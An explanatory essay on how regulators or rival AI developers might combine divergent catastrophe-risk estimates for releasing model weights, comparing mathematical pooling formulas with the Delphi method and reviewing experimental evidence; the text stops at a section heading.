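# Combining rival AI developers' risk estimates: structured discussion or mathematical pooling

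## Why rival developers' risk estimates need combining

A risk estimate is a stated probability that a defined harm follows from a defined action within a defined time. Without all three, nobody can check the number later. Companies building advanced AI systems sometimes plan irreversible steps, and rival companies may hold very different estimates of how likely such a step is to end in catastrophe. A regulator, an insurer or the companies together then have to turn those estimates into one judgement. They can collect the estimates separately and combine them by formula, or let the estimators exchange reasons before anyone settles on a number.

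Suppose three competing developers, A, B and C, have each trained a model of similar ability and could publish its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Each developer estimates the probability that one such release would lead to a catastrophe within two years. They define a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage, a definition that appears in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A puts the probability at 1%, B at 3% and C at 20%. It's impossible to tell from the estimates alone why C's is twenty times A's. C may have run an internal test that went badly and never published the result, or it may have read the same public evaluations as A and B and drawn a more pessimistic conclusion.

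The release is irreversible because the weights can be copied. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, repair it or cut off a customer. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, they can run and modify their own copies, which the developer cannot recall. The developer therefore can't correct a bad risk estimate by trial and error, the usual method. Physicists faced a similar difficulty before the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Arthur Compton later said he had approved the test after calculating the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million, according to News Sniffer's archived copy of the Guardian report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*.

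### When the lowest estimate decides

Suppose that developers A, B and C would each release a system if they put the risk below 2%, and only A's estimate is that low. A releases, and B and C bear the risk along with everyone else, even though they judged the same step too dangerous and held back themselves. AI executives increasingly say they are in this kind of situation, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described as a race they cannot safely slow on their own.

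The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave a general account of the problem. They imagine N agents who all care only about the common good, and who each proceed with an initiative if they judge its value to be positive. Nobody knows the true value, V\*. Each agent's estimate is V\* plus a random error, independent of the other agents' errors. If V\* is negative, the chance that any given agent mistakes it for positive is

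p = 1 − F(−V\*)

where F(x) is the probability that an error falls below x. The chance that at least one of the N agents makes this mistake, and so goes ahead, is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If an action's true value is −1 and estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent will wrongly judge the value to be positive about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is 40% with three agents and about 50% with four. A developer's low risk estimate corresponds to a high value estimate, so the more developers there are, the further the lowest risk estimate is likely to fall below the true risk.

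This result holds even though the agents are altruists and their errors balance out on average, because whoever errs most favourably makes the decision for all. Commercial rivals also have reasons to understate the risk, which can only make the problem worse. Being the most confident of the three therefore gives A a reason to doubt its 1% estimate. Bostrom and colleagues work out how much doubt is rational in a simple case. A lone agent should act if it estimates the action's net value to be above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, only if it exceeds the typical error.

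Giving every developer a veto creates the opposite error, because the highest estimate then decides and C's 20% blocks a release that may have been worth making. Bostrom and colleagues treat both errors as forms of the same problem, so adopting the most cautious estimate does not solve it in general.

When rival developers disagree about a risk, the first response is deliberation, in which they share data and reasoning in the hope of resolving the disagreement. This may not always work. Communication takes time and money, the developers may not know who the others are, and the relevant data may be dangerous to spread. Even people who have heard all the facts often still disagree.

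For those cases, Bostrom and colleagues propose that the parties defer to the group in how they act, even if they keep their own views. Where laws or customs already restrain unilateral action, the parties should follow them. Otherwise they should press for a majority vote among those able to take the step, and abide by the result. If they cannot communicate, each should imagine such a vote and act only if it expects that a majority would be in favour. There is some precedent for rivals agreeing to wait. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February.

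A majority vote on a yes-or-no step in effect uses the median estimate. For A, B and C the median is 3%, so if all three tolerate risks up to 2%, the release loses by two votes to one; if they tolerate 5%, it passes by the same margin. In the model above, with three agents and a true value of −1, a vote cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 40% to about 7%, even if the agents don't share their reasons. This result depends heavily on their errors being independent. If all three developers had relied on the same flawed public test, they would tend to err in the same direction. If their errors were identical, the vote would do no better than a lone agent, which has a 16% chance of being wrong.

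A vote also requires deciding who gets to vote. If only the companies able to make the release can vote, the people who would suffer from it are left out, as is any company that abandoned such work because it seemed too dangerous. If a company that intends to go ahead whatever the result can vote, it influences its rivals without being bound itself. Bostrom and colleagues raise these difficulties but don't resolve them. They also consider the objection that lone actors have sometimes served the public, as Daniel Ellsberg arguably did by leaking the Pentagon Papers. They reply that failures of unilateral action may be less memorable than successes.

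### What developers disclose in late 2026

Combining risk estimates requires developers to have them and be willing to state them. On 5 October 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the risk from AI in the worst case. None of the four companies' staff could do so, according to Stan (2026) in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, and SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered "I don't know", and said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the response "flippant at best", as Izaguirre reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Shane Cahill of Meta did not have the precise framework in front of him, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End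 in Human Extinction’*. The witnesses included senior staff such as the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Google's global director for AI policy, according to Chen (2026) in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*.

Dwyer's answer makes some sense, because if a 1% risk is already too high, the decision is the same whether the risk is 1% or 20%. But a rule against 1% risks still requires an estimate, since someone has to judge whether a particular model's risk is below 1%.

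Individuals have been more willing to give odds. At the same hearing, Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, called it "more likely than not" that humanity loses control of AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. These estimates concern AI as a whole rather than a particular release, so A, B and C could not use them to answer the question they face.

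Company documents mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. Headings in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rate expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low", and unknown severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". The report makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats. Anthropic also planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* describes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as built around capability thresholds. These thresholds specify what a model can do but not how likely harm is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the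 frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

No joint numerical estimate by rival developers appears to be public. The nearest thing is a June 2026 open letter that warned about AI-derived bioweapons and called for more safeguards. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cosigned it with senior figures from Microsoft and Meta, Axios reported. The physicist Max Tegmark wants several companies to produce such an estimate by using an agreed method to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

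### Two ways of reaching one judgement

Pooling means combining several estimates into one by a fixed formula. Each developer gives a first-round estimate privately, before any contact with the others. If developers A, B and C estimate 1%, 3% and 20%, the mean is 8% and the median is 3%. No developer can persuade another to change its estimate, and any outsider can check the arithmetic. But the calculation leaves out C's reasons. If C's estimate rests on evidence that only C has, A and B do not learn of it, and the median stays at 3% whether C answers 20% or 90%.

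In structured deliberation, estimators follow set rules and see each other's estimates or reasons before giving a final answer. A neutral person or body, called the facilitator, runs the rounds. In the Delphi method, participants receive anonymous feedback and revise their estimates. In the IDEA protocol, they discuss the question and then estimate again in private. Both methods usually end by pooling the revised estimates, so structured deliberation overlaps with mathematical pooling. Consensus discussion asks the group to agree on a single estimate. In any of these procedures, C could describe its failed test, if there was one, and A could point out a flaw in it. But C might also prevail by sounding certain, or give way because two rivals outnumber it. In either case, the group would agree more closely without having learned anything new.

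### Measuring whether an estimate was any good

Experimenters who compare such methods often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions with 20% each time, and two of the ten events occur. The score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16. Answering 1% each time would have scored 0.196.

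The 20% forecaster is also well calibrated, which means that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. But accuracy also depends on distinguishing the events that will happen from those that won't. Someone who did this by giving 90% to the two events that happened and 5% to the other eight would score 0.004, which is far better.

A single release provides much less evidence. If no catastrophe follows, A scores 0.0001 and C scores 0.04. A's better score is only weak evidence of better judgment, because even if C's 20% estimate were exactly right, there would be an 80% chance of no catastrophe in the two years. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between estimates when risks are small. When the true risk is 1%, a developer who says 3% has an average penalty only 0.0004 points higher than one who says 1%.

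The software engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to extinction odds because nobody has observed such an event and no field has a record of predicting one. He is right that nobody can check these numbers directly. Still, a company that releases a model has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it wrote a figure down, and a figure at least lets others see and dispute that judgement. Gold's point is harder to answer when applied to the evidence on methods for combining estimates. Experiments can show which methods do better on questions with known answers, but applying their results to an unprecedented catastrophe requires a further inference.

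## Pooling estimates made independently

Before the developers make their estimates, a regulator or other neutral body has to word the question. It has to specify the action, the harm and the period, and say what "leads to" means. If terrorists use the released model in an attack they could have carried out anyway, one developer may count the deaths and another may not. Their estimates will then differ even if they agree about everything else.

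Each developer submits a sealed first-round estimate by the same deadline. Otherwise, the last developer to answer could choose its number after seeing the others, or drift towards them unintentionally. The neutral body announces the pooling formula before anyone opens the estimates. Afterwards it publishes the pooled estimate, ideally with the three individual ones.

The rules should also cover missing answers. If B submits nothing and the organisers leave B out, the mean of the other two estimates is 10.5%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combines repeated forecasts by an AI system, counts a failed forecast as 50%, and the same rule here would raise the mean to 23.7%. Leaving B out makes more sense when the event is rare, but the organisers should choose the rule before they know who has not submitted an estimate.

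### Three formulas

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number, and the median is the middle estimate. The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. The organisers convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the nth root for n estimates, and convert the result back into a probability. For 1%, 3% and 20% the three formulas give:

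- Mean: (1% + 3% + 20%) / 3 = 8%
- Median: 3%
- Geometric mean of odds: (1/99 × 3/97 × 1/4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0427, and 0.0427 / 1.0427 ≈ 4.1%

Taking the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. On that scale the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 10% to 1%, so very low estimates strongly affect the result. If A lowered its estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the mean would fall only to 7.7% and the median would stay at 3%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop to 1.9%. An estimate of exactly zero would make the pooled estimate zero whatever the others thought, so organisers who use this formula need to set a minimum.

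The choice of formula can determine whether the release goes ahead. If the developers tolerate risks up to 5%, the release is blocked under the mean but allowed under the other two formulas. Anyone who chose the formula after seeing the estimates could therefore choose the outcome. Announcing the formula beforehand prevents this, and an auditor can later check that the organisers used it.

### Why averaging reduces error

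Think of each estimate as the true risk plus an error. Suppose that the estimators are unbiased, so that their errors average out to zero over many questions. Suppose also that each estimator's error has the same variance v (its average squared size), and that any two estimators' errors have the same correlation r. The error of the mean is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Its variance is

[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

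The first term in the square brackets comes from the estimators' own errors, and the second from each pair's tendency to err together.

With three developers and r = 0, the variance falls to 0.33v, because one developer's overestimate often offsets another's underestimate. With r = 0.6, it falls only to 0.73v, and adding more developers doesn't help much because the variance cannot fall below rv. Even a thousand developers with r = 0.6 would give a higher variance than two whose errors were independent.

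These assumptions fit small probabilities poorly. If the true risk is 1%, an estimate can be 19 percentage points too high but never more than one point too low. Log-odds have no lower limit, so equal and symmetrical errors are more plausible on that scale. Applied to log-odds, the formula describes the error of the geometric mean of odds.

A bias that everyone shares is a different problem. If each estimate is off by b on average, in the same direction, the expected squared error of the mean is

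b² + v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Averaging reduces the errors specific to each developer but not the error they share. If a flawed public test led A, B and C each to put the risk five points too low, their mean would also be five points too low. If their estimates were also close together, the developers might be more confident than they should be.

Pooling partly cancels biases that run in opposite directions. In *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, Martini and Sprenger (2015) imagine asking an environmentalist and an employee of a company that wants to exploit a natural habitat how much damage development would do. The two will usually give quite different answers, even if both are honest and have the same information. Three AI developers are more like three employees of such companies, so their biases probably run in the same direction and would not cancel in this way.

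*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* shows that the mean's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual scores, because the Brier score squares the error. This holds whether or not the estimates are biased or correlated. The other two formulas lack this guarantee, and the estimates of A, B and C illustrate why.

| | Brier score if no catastrophe follows | Brier score if one does |
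|---|---|---|
| Average of the three developers' own scores | 0.0137 | 0.854 |
| Mean (8%) | 0.0064 | 0.846 |
| Median (3%) | 0.0009 | 0.941 |
| Geometric mean of odds (4.1%) | 0.0017 | 0.920 |

The mean scores better than the developers do on average, by the same small margin whether or not the catastrophe occurs. That margin equals the variance of the three estimates, so it would be zero if they were identical. The median and the geometric mean of odds score better than the mean if the catastrophe doesn't occur, but worse than the developers do on average if it does. A regulator worried mainly about missing a real danger might therefore prefer the mean.

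### How well simple formulas do

In 1906 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox and found that their median was within nine pounds of the truth. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research on combining forecasts and finds that simple averages are hard to beat, even with more elaborate methods. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equal-weight average came third on the yearly data. The literature is split on whether the mean or the median does better. Most of it concerns quantities such as economic growth, whereas a risk estimate is a probability.

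The results for probabilities are similar. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten AI forecasts on each question and got Brier scores of 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median, both much better than a single forecast picked at random. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median of thirty forecasts generally beat the mean in data from forecasting tournaments.

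Averaging improves professional economists' forecasts less. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, the combined forecast was off by about 20%, compared with 22% for a randomly chosen forecaster. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), which reported these figures, also found that the individual forecasts do not scatter evenly around the truth. Part of the error is therefore bias, which averaging does not reliably remove.

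Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used the same survey to study how accuracy improves as the group grows. The equal-correlation model above matched their data almost perfectly. The paper's 2026 version shows that a suitable choice of parameters makes this match nearly automatic, so it isn't evidence that every pair of economists is equally correlated. The study also found that five to ten forecasters capture most of the gain in accuracy. Three developers would be short of that, but there may not be many more companies able to answer the question.

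The strongest evidence against averaging comes from Roger Cooke, who has spent decades collecting expert judgements that he can check against true values. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels with 698 experts. The average correlation between two experts on a panel was 0.39, at which averaging three estimates would leave an error variance of 0.59v. Averaging the experts' central estimates was barely better than picking an expert at random, because a few estimates were wrong by enormous factors and dominated the averages. Adding experts made this worse. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) concludes that organisers should ask each expert for a full probability distribution and combine the distributions.

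Cooke's experts were estimating quantities, such as the volume of a volcanic eruption, for which an estimate can be wrong by a factor of a million. An estimate of a probability cannot be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, so one extreme estimate cannot distort the average as much. The problem still occurs here in a mild form, since C's 20% makes up five-sixths of the total behind the 8% mean.

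*Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 formulas on up to three sets of probability estimates. In the first set, 25 participants, mostly postgraduate students and early-career researchers, judged whether 25 findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The other two sets came from a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. In one, 150 people answered 155 questions, and in the other, 4,844 people answered subsets of 304 questions. The formulas included the mean, the median and weighted averages that favoured people who gave narrower ranges, wrote longer comments or did well in a quiz.

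The choice of formula made little difference. Brier scores ran from 0.11 to 0.15 on the first set, from 0.09 to 0.10 on the second and from 0.06 to 0.08 on the third. The mean and the median often ranked near the bottom, but Hanea and colleagues considered none of the differences significant. In the first two sets, participants had discussed the questions before giving the estimates that were pooled, so only the third comes close to testing sealed estimates. The median did slightly better than the mean in that set.

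The formula that ranked highest overall extremizes the mean, pushing it away from 50% on the theory that averages tend to be too cautious. Hanea and colleagues tuned it on questions whose answers they already knew. Their setting for the replication data, where about half of the findings replicated, would turn the 8% mean of A, B and C into roughly 0.002%, so using it to estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe would be reckless.

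Performance weighting, another refinement, gives more weight to estimators who did well on earlier questions. Peng, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), with 70 AI forecasters in 16 overlapping comparisons. In 11 of the comparisons, a weighted average of two weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one. Adding more forecasters did not consistently help. Developers have no record of predicting AI catastrophes from which to calculate such weights, and a good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

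Peng and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that forecasts from leading AI models can be highly correlated. If A, B and C each consult their own model when they estimate the risk, their errors may be more alike than we would expect from companies working separately.

Most of these studies compare one formula with another. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler considered both formulas and discussion in a 1999 review, *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis*. They judged mathematical combination slightly better than behavioural methods, in which the experts interact, and found that simple rules did about as well as complicated ones. But they thought no single process was best in all circumstances, and a good one might use both. Their review also predates the tournaments that produced much of the current evidence on structured deliberation. A slight advantage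 for formulas is plausible if discussion makes the estimators' errors more alike, because discussion then improves the combined estimate only when what they learn outweighs the independence they lose.

### What pooling preserves and what it misses

Pooling is easy to check and leaves no room for persuasion. Three companies can do it in an afternoon without their staff meeting. It also preserves dissent if the organisers publish the individual estimates. A regulator would want to know that C had said 20%, but the pooled 8% alone could also come from three developers who all said 8%.

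Pooling still produces an estimate when someone has misread the question, and nothing in the numbers reveals the mistake. Suppose A estimated the chance that this one release leads to a catastrophe, while C estimated the chance for all the models that developers will release over the next two years. Their pooled estimate would answer neither question. In the replication study, Hanea and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they understood each claim, from 1 for no idea to 7 for perfectly clear. Such ratings can identify people who know they are confused, but someone who has confidently misread the question will give it a 7.

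A formula also cannot detect whether two estimates rest on the same evidence, which affects how they should be combined. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out which formulas are correct under which conditions. Suppose two sources each put the probability of some event at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If both rely on the same evidence, the geometric mean of their odds gives the right answer, 80%. If they started from even odds and then saw independent evidence, multiplying their odds (4 × 4 = 16) gives the right answer, about 94%.

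The same ambiguity affects A's 1% and B's 3%. If both are based on the same public evaluation, they are little more than one opinion, and the median of 3% counts that opinion twice. If A and B ran separate tests and found little to worry about, C's 20% looks more like an outlier. Two developers with separate bad results could justify a pooled estimate higher than either had given, which no average can produce. The organisers can only tell which of these situations they are in by asking the developers for their reasons.

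## The Delphi method: anonymous rounds with feedback

In the Delphi method, people who never meet exchange estimates and sometimes reasons. The method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In one early project there, researchers tried to combine the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, whose published predictions anyone could check within a day. In 1953 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added the repeated questioning with feedback that defines Delphi. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote that its purpose was to obtain the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts. Much of the later dispute about Delphi is over whether it makes that consensus reliable or only produces agreement.

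The method spread after Helmer and Theodore Gordon used it in 1964 to forecast new technologies. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) guessed that well over a hundred studies were finished, under way or planned.

### How a Delphi exercise runs

Suppose a facilitator asks developers A, B and C the question about releasing a model's weights. Each returns a first-round estimate and, in fuller versions of the method, a rationale. The facilitator then writes a summary without names, usually giving the median and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. If the estimates are 1%, 3% and 20%, the quartiles are 2% and 11.5% under one common convention. With so few participants, listing all three estimates would be simpler.

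The developers read the summary and send second-round estimates, which may be the same as before. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the facilitator invites anyone whose answer lies outside the quartiles (here, A and C) to defend or reconsider it. But B could also have misread the question or hold private evidence, so it makes sense to ask everyone for a rationale. The facilitator repeats the cycle until a stopping rule applies, then pools the last estimates, usually giving them equal weight.

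### What the four features guard against

Delphi's designers were reacting to the faults of meetings. The person who talks most in a meeting often has the most influence, and Dalkey saw very little correlation between how hard people press their views and how much they know. Anonymity is supposed to reduce this influence. If A and B don't know that the 20% came from C, they can't dismiss it because of C's reputation or adopt it out of deference.

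Repeated rounds let people correct a hasty answer or a misreading. Someone who has defended a number in front of rivals may be reluctant to drop it, but in a Delphi exercise B can go from 3% to 8% and only the facilitator knows whose estimate changed.

Controlled feedback keeps out what Dalkey called noise, meaning talk that serves the interests of the group or its members rather than helping to solve the problem. Among competing developers, this might include complaints about one another's safety records. The facilitator passes on only what bears on the question. This gives the facilitator a lot of power, because the participants have no other way to share information. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, says that an effective facilitator can dramatically improve the chance of success. A careless one could leave C's failed test out of the summary, and A and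 B would not learn about it.

Statistical aggregation doesn't require agreement. C can stay at 20% through the final round and its estimate still counts, though it would barely affect a median.

Anonymity is harder to keep in a small group. One Delphi exercise on AI risk had 272 experts, so any of them could go unrecognised. With only three developers, describing an unpublished test may reveal which of them ran it.

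### Three kinds of feedback

Experimenters have tried three procedures between rounds. In the simplest, called iteration only, participants answer the same question again without learning anything about the other answers. With statistical feedback, they see figures such as the median and quartiles. In the fullest version, they also see rationales, the only kind of feedback from which A and B could learn what happened in C's test.

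Suppose the developers see only statistics, and A moves up to 2% while C comes down to 10%. The mean falls from 8% to 5%, although nobody has learned anything about the model. The median stays at 3% because B's estimate is unchanged and still in the middle. Suppose instead that C's rationale describes a bad test result. A goes from 1% to 4% and B from 3% to 6%, while C accepts a point that A made and comes down to 15%. The median doubles to 6%, but the mean rises only from 8% to 8.3%. The spread narrows in both cases, so an observer who saw only the convergence couldn't tell whether the developers had exchanged evidence.

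Dalkey's experiments at RAND in 1968 mostly tested statistical feedback. The participants were students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of 11 to 30. They answered questions whose answers could be found in an almanac, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between rounds they saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers. The group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. None of the eleven groups got worse on more questions than it improved on. The typical improvement was small, much smaller than the fall in the spread of answers.

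To test whether the students would have improved just by thinking again, Dalkey had two groups answer 20 questions twice without feedback. One group waited a day between rounds, and its median improved on nine questions and worsened on nine. A control group that received feedback improved on eight and worsened on five. The other group waited half an hour, and its median improved on four questions and worsened on seven. Thinking again evidently did little by itself, but with 20 questions per group, the advantage of feedback could easily be due to chance.

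Dalkey attributes the improvement to the students who kept their first answers, who tended to be more accurate than those who revised. When the revisers move towards the group's average, that average moves towards the answers of the students who didn't revise, and so usually towards the truth. But the distance between a student's answer and the median best predicted whether the student would revise, while distance from the true answer had a much weaker effect. C is therefore under the most pressure to revise, however good its test was.

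Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. In the first round, groups whose members agreed closely tended to be more accurate. After feedback, the same degree of agreement went with larger errors. If A, B and C had all said 3% before seeing one another's answers, their agreement would be some evidence that they were right. It would be weaker evidence if they arrived at 3% after the facilitator had sent them a median of 3%. Dalkey suggested telling participants only where they stood in the group, for instance that 90% of the others had given lower answers, so that they would have no number to aim for.

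### Whether rationales help

In Dalkey's own test, students who were shown each other's reasons improved no more than a control group that had the same rounds without them. In the first group, students whose second-round answers fell outside the quartiles wrote down their reasons, and the experimenters sent a summary to the whole group before the third round. Dalkey thought the reasons didn't help because the students were exchanging further opinions, not hard information. None of the experiments tested the effect of adding a new fact to the feedback, which is the case that matters most if C has private evidence.

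Gene Rowe and George Wright compared all three kinds of feedback in an experiment published in 1996. People who saw reasons changed their estimates less than people who saw only statistics or nothing, but the changes they did make tended to improve accuracy. This is desirable, because estimators should respond to good arguments and ignore numbers that come without any.

In 2011 Fergus Bolger, Andrew Stranieri, Wright and John Yearwood examined whether Delphi raises accuracy or only induces consensus, by modelling what led people forecasting Australian rules football to change their minds. Their results supported the idea that less confident forecasters are readier to change, according to *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023). This should make the group more accurate if confident people are usually right, but Dalkey's results with students give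 little reason to assume they are. The correlation between the students' confidence and their accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups, and the most confident students did no better than their group as a whole.

Bolger and colleagues (2023) define virtuous opinion change as a change that makes an answer more accurate. To study it without recruiting hundreds of real groups, they simulated the other group members. They first collected answers and reasons from 30 people. Another 252 people, recruited online, then made ten yes-or-no forecasts, including whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory, and gave a reason and a confidence level for each. They then saw between 6 and 18 answers from the first 30 people, with reasons attached, and could revise their own. The experimenters selected the answers so that two-thirds disagreed with the participant's own.

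Participants rarely changed their answers, revising just over one in ten even in the conditions with the most revision. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve overall. Neither showing three different reasons for each side instead of one nor changing the size of the simulated group affected accuracy. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but their changes were no more likely to be improvements.

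This is a discouraging result for rationales, although the study's design made it hard for them to help. Every participant was shown a majority that disagreed with them, so the majority's view gave no clue to the right answer. On eight of the ten questions most participants were initially right, so the majority they saw was usually wrong, and following it would have made them less accurate. Only the quality of the arguments could have helped, and on questions about world events good arguments often support the outcome that doesn't happen. Participants also had to answer yes or no, so they couldn't make small revisions, as a developer could by moving from 1% to 2% after finding C's argument partly convincing. Bolger and colleagues point out that opinions shift considerably more in Delphi surveys outside the laboratory.

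The low rate of revision fits a broader finding that people give others' views too little weight. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, suggest countering this by increasing participants' involvement and motivation. They also recommend eliciting detailed reasoning and using it as the feedback, since reasoning is the best clue to the truth. A and B could evaluate a rationale that described what C tested, what the model did and how C got from that result to 20%, but not one that read only "We consider the risk substantial."

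### Delphi against plain averaging

The obvious simpler alternative to Delphi is to average the first-round estimates and stop there. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, found that Delphi groups did better than such averages in 12 studies, worse in two, and equally well in two. If the methods were equally good and the studies independent, Delphi would win 12 or more of the 14 untied comparisons less than 1% of the time. Delphi also beat ordinary meetings in most of a smaller set of studies, but it did not consistently beat other structured procedures.

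Such a tally counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one, and it can't correct for unpublished failed experiments. The studies also differ in what they call Delphi. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* observes that there are few validation studies and that these often leave out the relevant conditions, so it's hard to tell which parts of the procedure improve accuracy. The tally supports doing a second round, but it doesn't show how much a second round improves accuracy or whether the rationales or the statistics cause the improvement.

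*An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* compared four methods, including Delphi and consensus discussion, that established work groups used to forecast real sales. All four were more accurate than the average of the members' earlier forecasts, which were biased. But one of the largest improvements came in Delphi's first round, before participants had received any feedback. Perhaps people took more care when they answered again as part of a formal exercise. Whatever the reason, comparing Delphi's final estimates with ones made before the exercise can overstate the effect of feedback.

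Most of Dalkey's evidence comes from students estimating facts, such as figures about telephones in Africa. He chose questions with known answers so that he could check the estimates, and he warned against applying the results to experts without care. The students had similar general knowledge and nothing to gain from any particular answer. Developers have specialised knowledge, some of it private, so Delphi would have more information to combine than it had at RAND. They also have a commercial interest in the pooled estimate, which gives them a reason to mislead one another. The experiments could therefore understate how well Delphi would work among honest developers and overstate how well it would work among those who misreport their estimates for commercial gain.

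### Sackman's critique

The most thorough attack on Delphi came from within RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 studies and recommended that governments, companies and other institutions stop using the conventional method until it was validated. He called its consensus "specious". In his view, the median acts as the "correct" answer, and participants who resist it face another tedious round of the same questions. Only the first-round estimates are independent, so a narrower range of answers in later rounds may make the result look more precise than it is.

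Sackman drew on a 1938 experiment by Douglas McGregor, who asked 246 people to predict the following year's membership of the Communist Party of the United States. Only 7% gave a number between 150,000 and 200,000. McGregor later gave the same people false figures for earlier years, five times the true ones, and 76% then predicted a number in that range. The true membership was about 35,000. The experiment doesn't test Delphi directly, because McGregor presented his figures as facts and a Delphi median only summarizes opinion, but it shows how readily people adopt a number when they have little else to go on. The seven members of an early Delphi panel also converged on a wrong answer, though no one had misled them. After four rounds, they agreed that Adlai Stevenson would win the 1952 presidential election, which Dwight Eisenhower won.

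Another objection is that participants can give the questions too little thought. Sackman timed himself on a 207-question Delphi questionnaire and averaged 19 seconds per question, about as long as the organisers had told participants to expect. He had no confidence in his answers. He also argued that anonymity lets everyone avoid blame, because the participants can disown the group's result, the organiser merely reports it, and the client had no part in it. He also thought that Delphi suppresses the open argument that a poorly understood subject most needs.

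Some of these faults are easy to avoid. Three companies considering one irreversible release can spend weeks on a single question. The facilitator can also record who said what and publish the names after the decision, so that estimates stay anonymous during the rounds but everyone remains accountable for them. The loss of independence is harder to avoid, because any feedback informative enough to help participants can also sway them.

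Defenders of Delphi reply that many experiments tested a reduced version. Rowe and Wright found important differences between the typical laboratory procedure and the original concept, which make it difficult to generalise about the method. In many of these laboratory studies, participants saw a median or a mean but no rationales. Those studies measured the influence of a number more than the effect of exchanging reasons. The reply is fair, but Dalkey tested rationales and saw no benefit, and in the 2023 study everyone received rationales and there was no net gain. The 1996 experiment supports the defenders. Together, the results suggest that rationales help when they contain something the reader didn't know, which they rarely do when students or members of the public exchange views on general questions.

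Sackman's own standard supports the same conclusion. He counted a consensus as authentic if people reached it through more information and argument, and he objected to changes of opinion that came mainly from seeing the statistics. A and B would meet that standard if they raised their estimates after reading about C's test, but C would not if it lowered its estimate to 5% because it was tired of being the outlier.

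### When to stop

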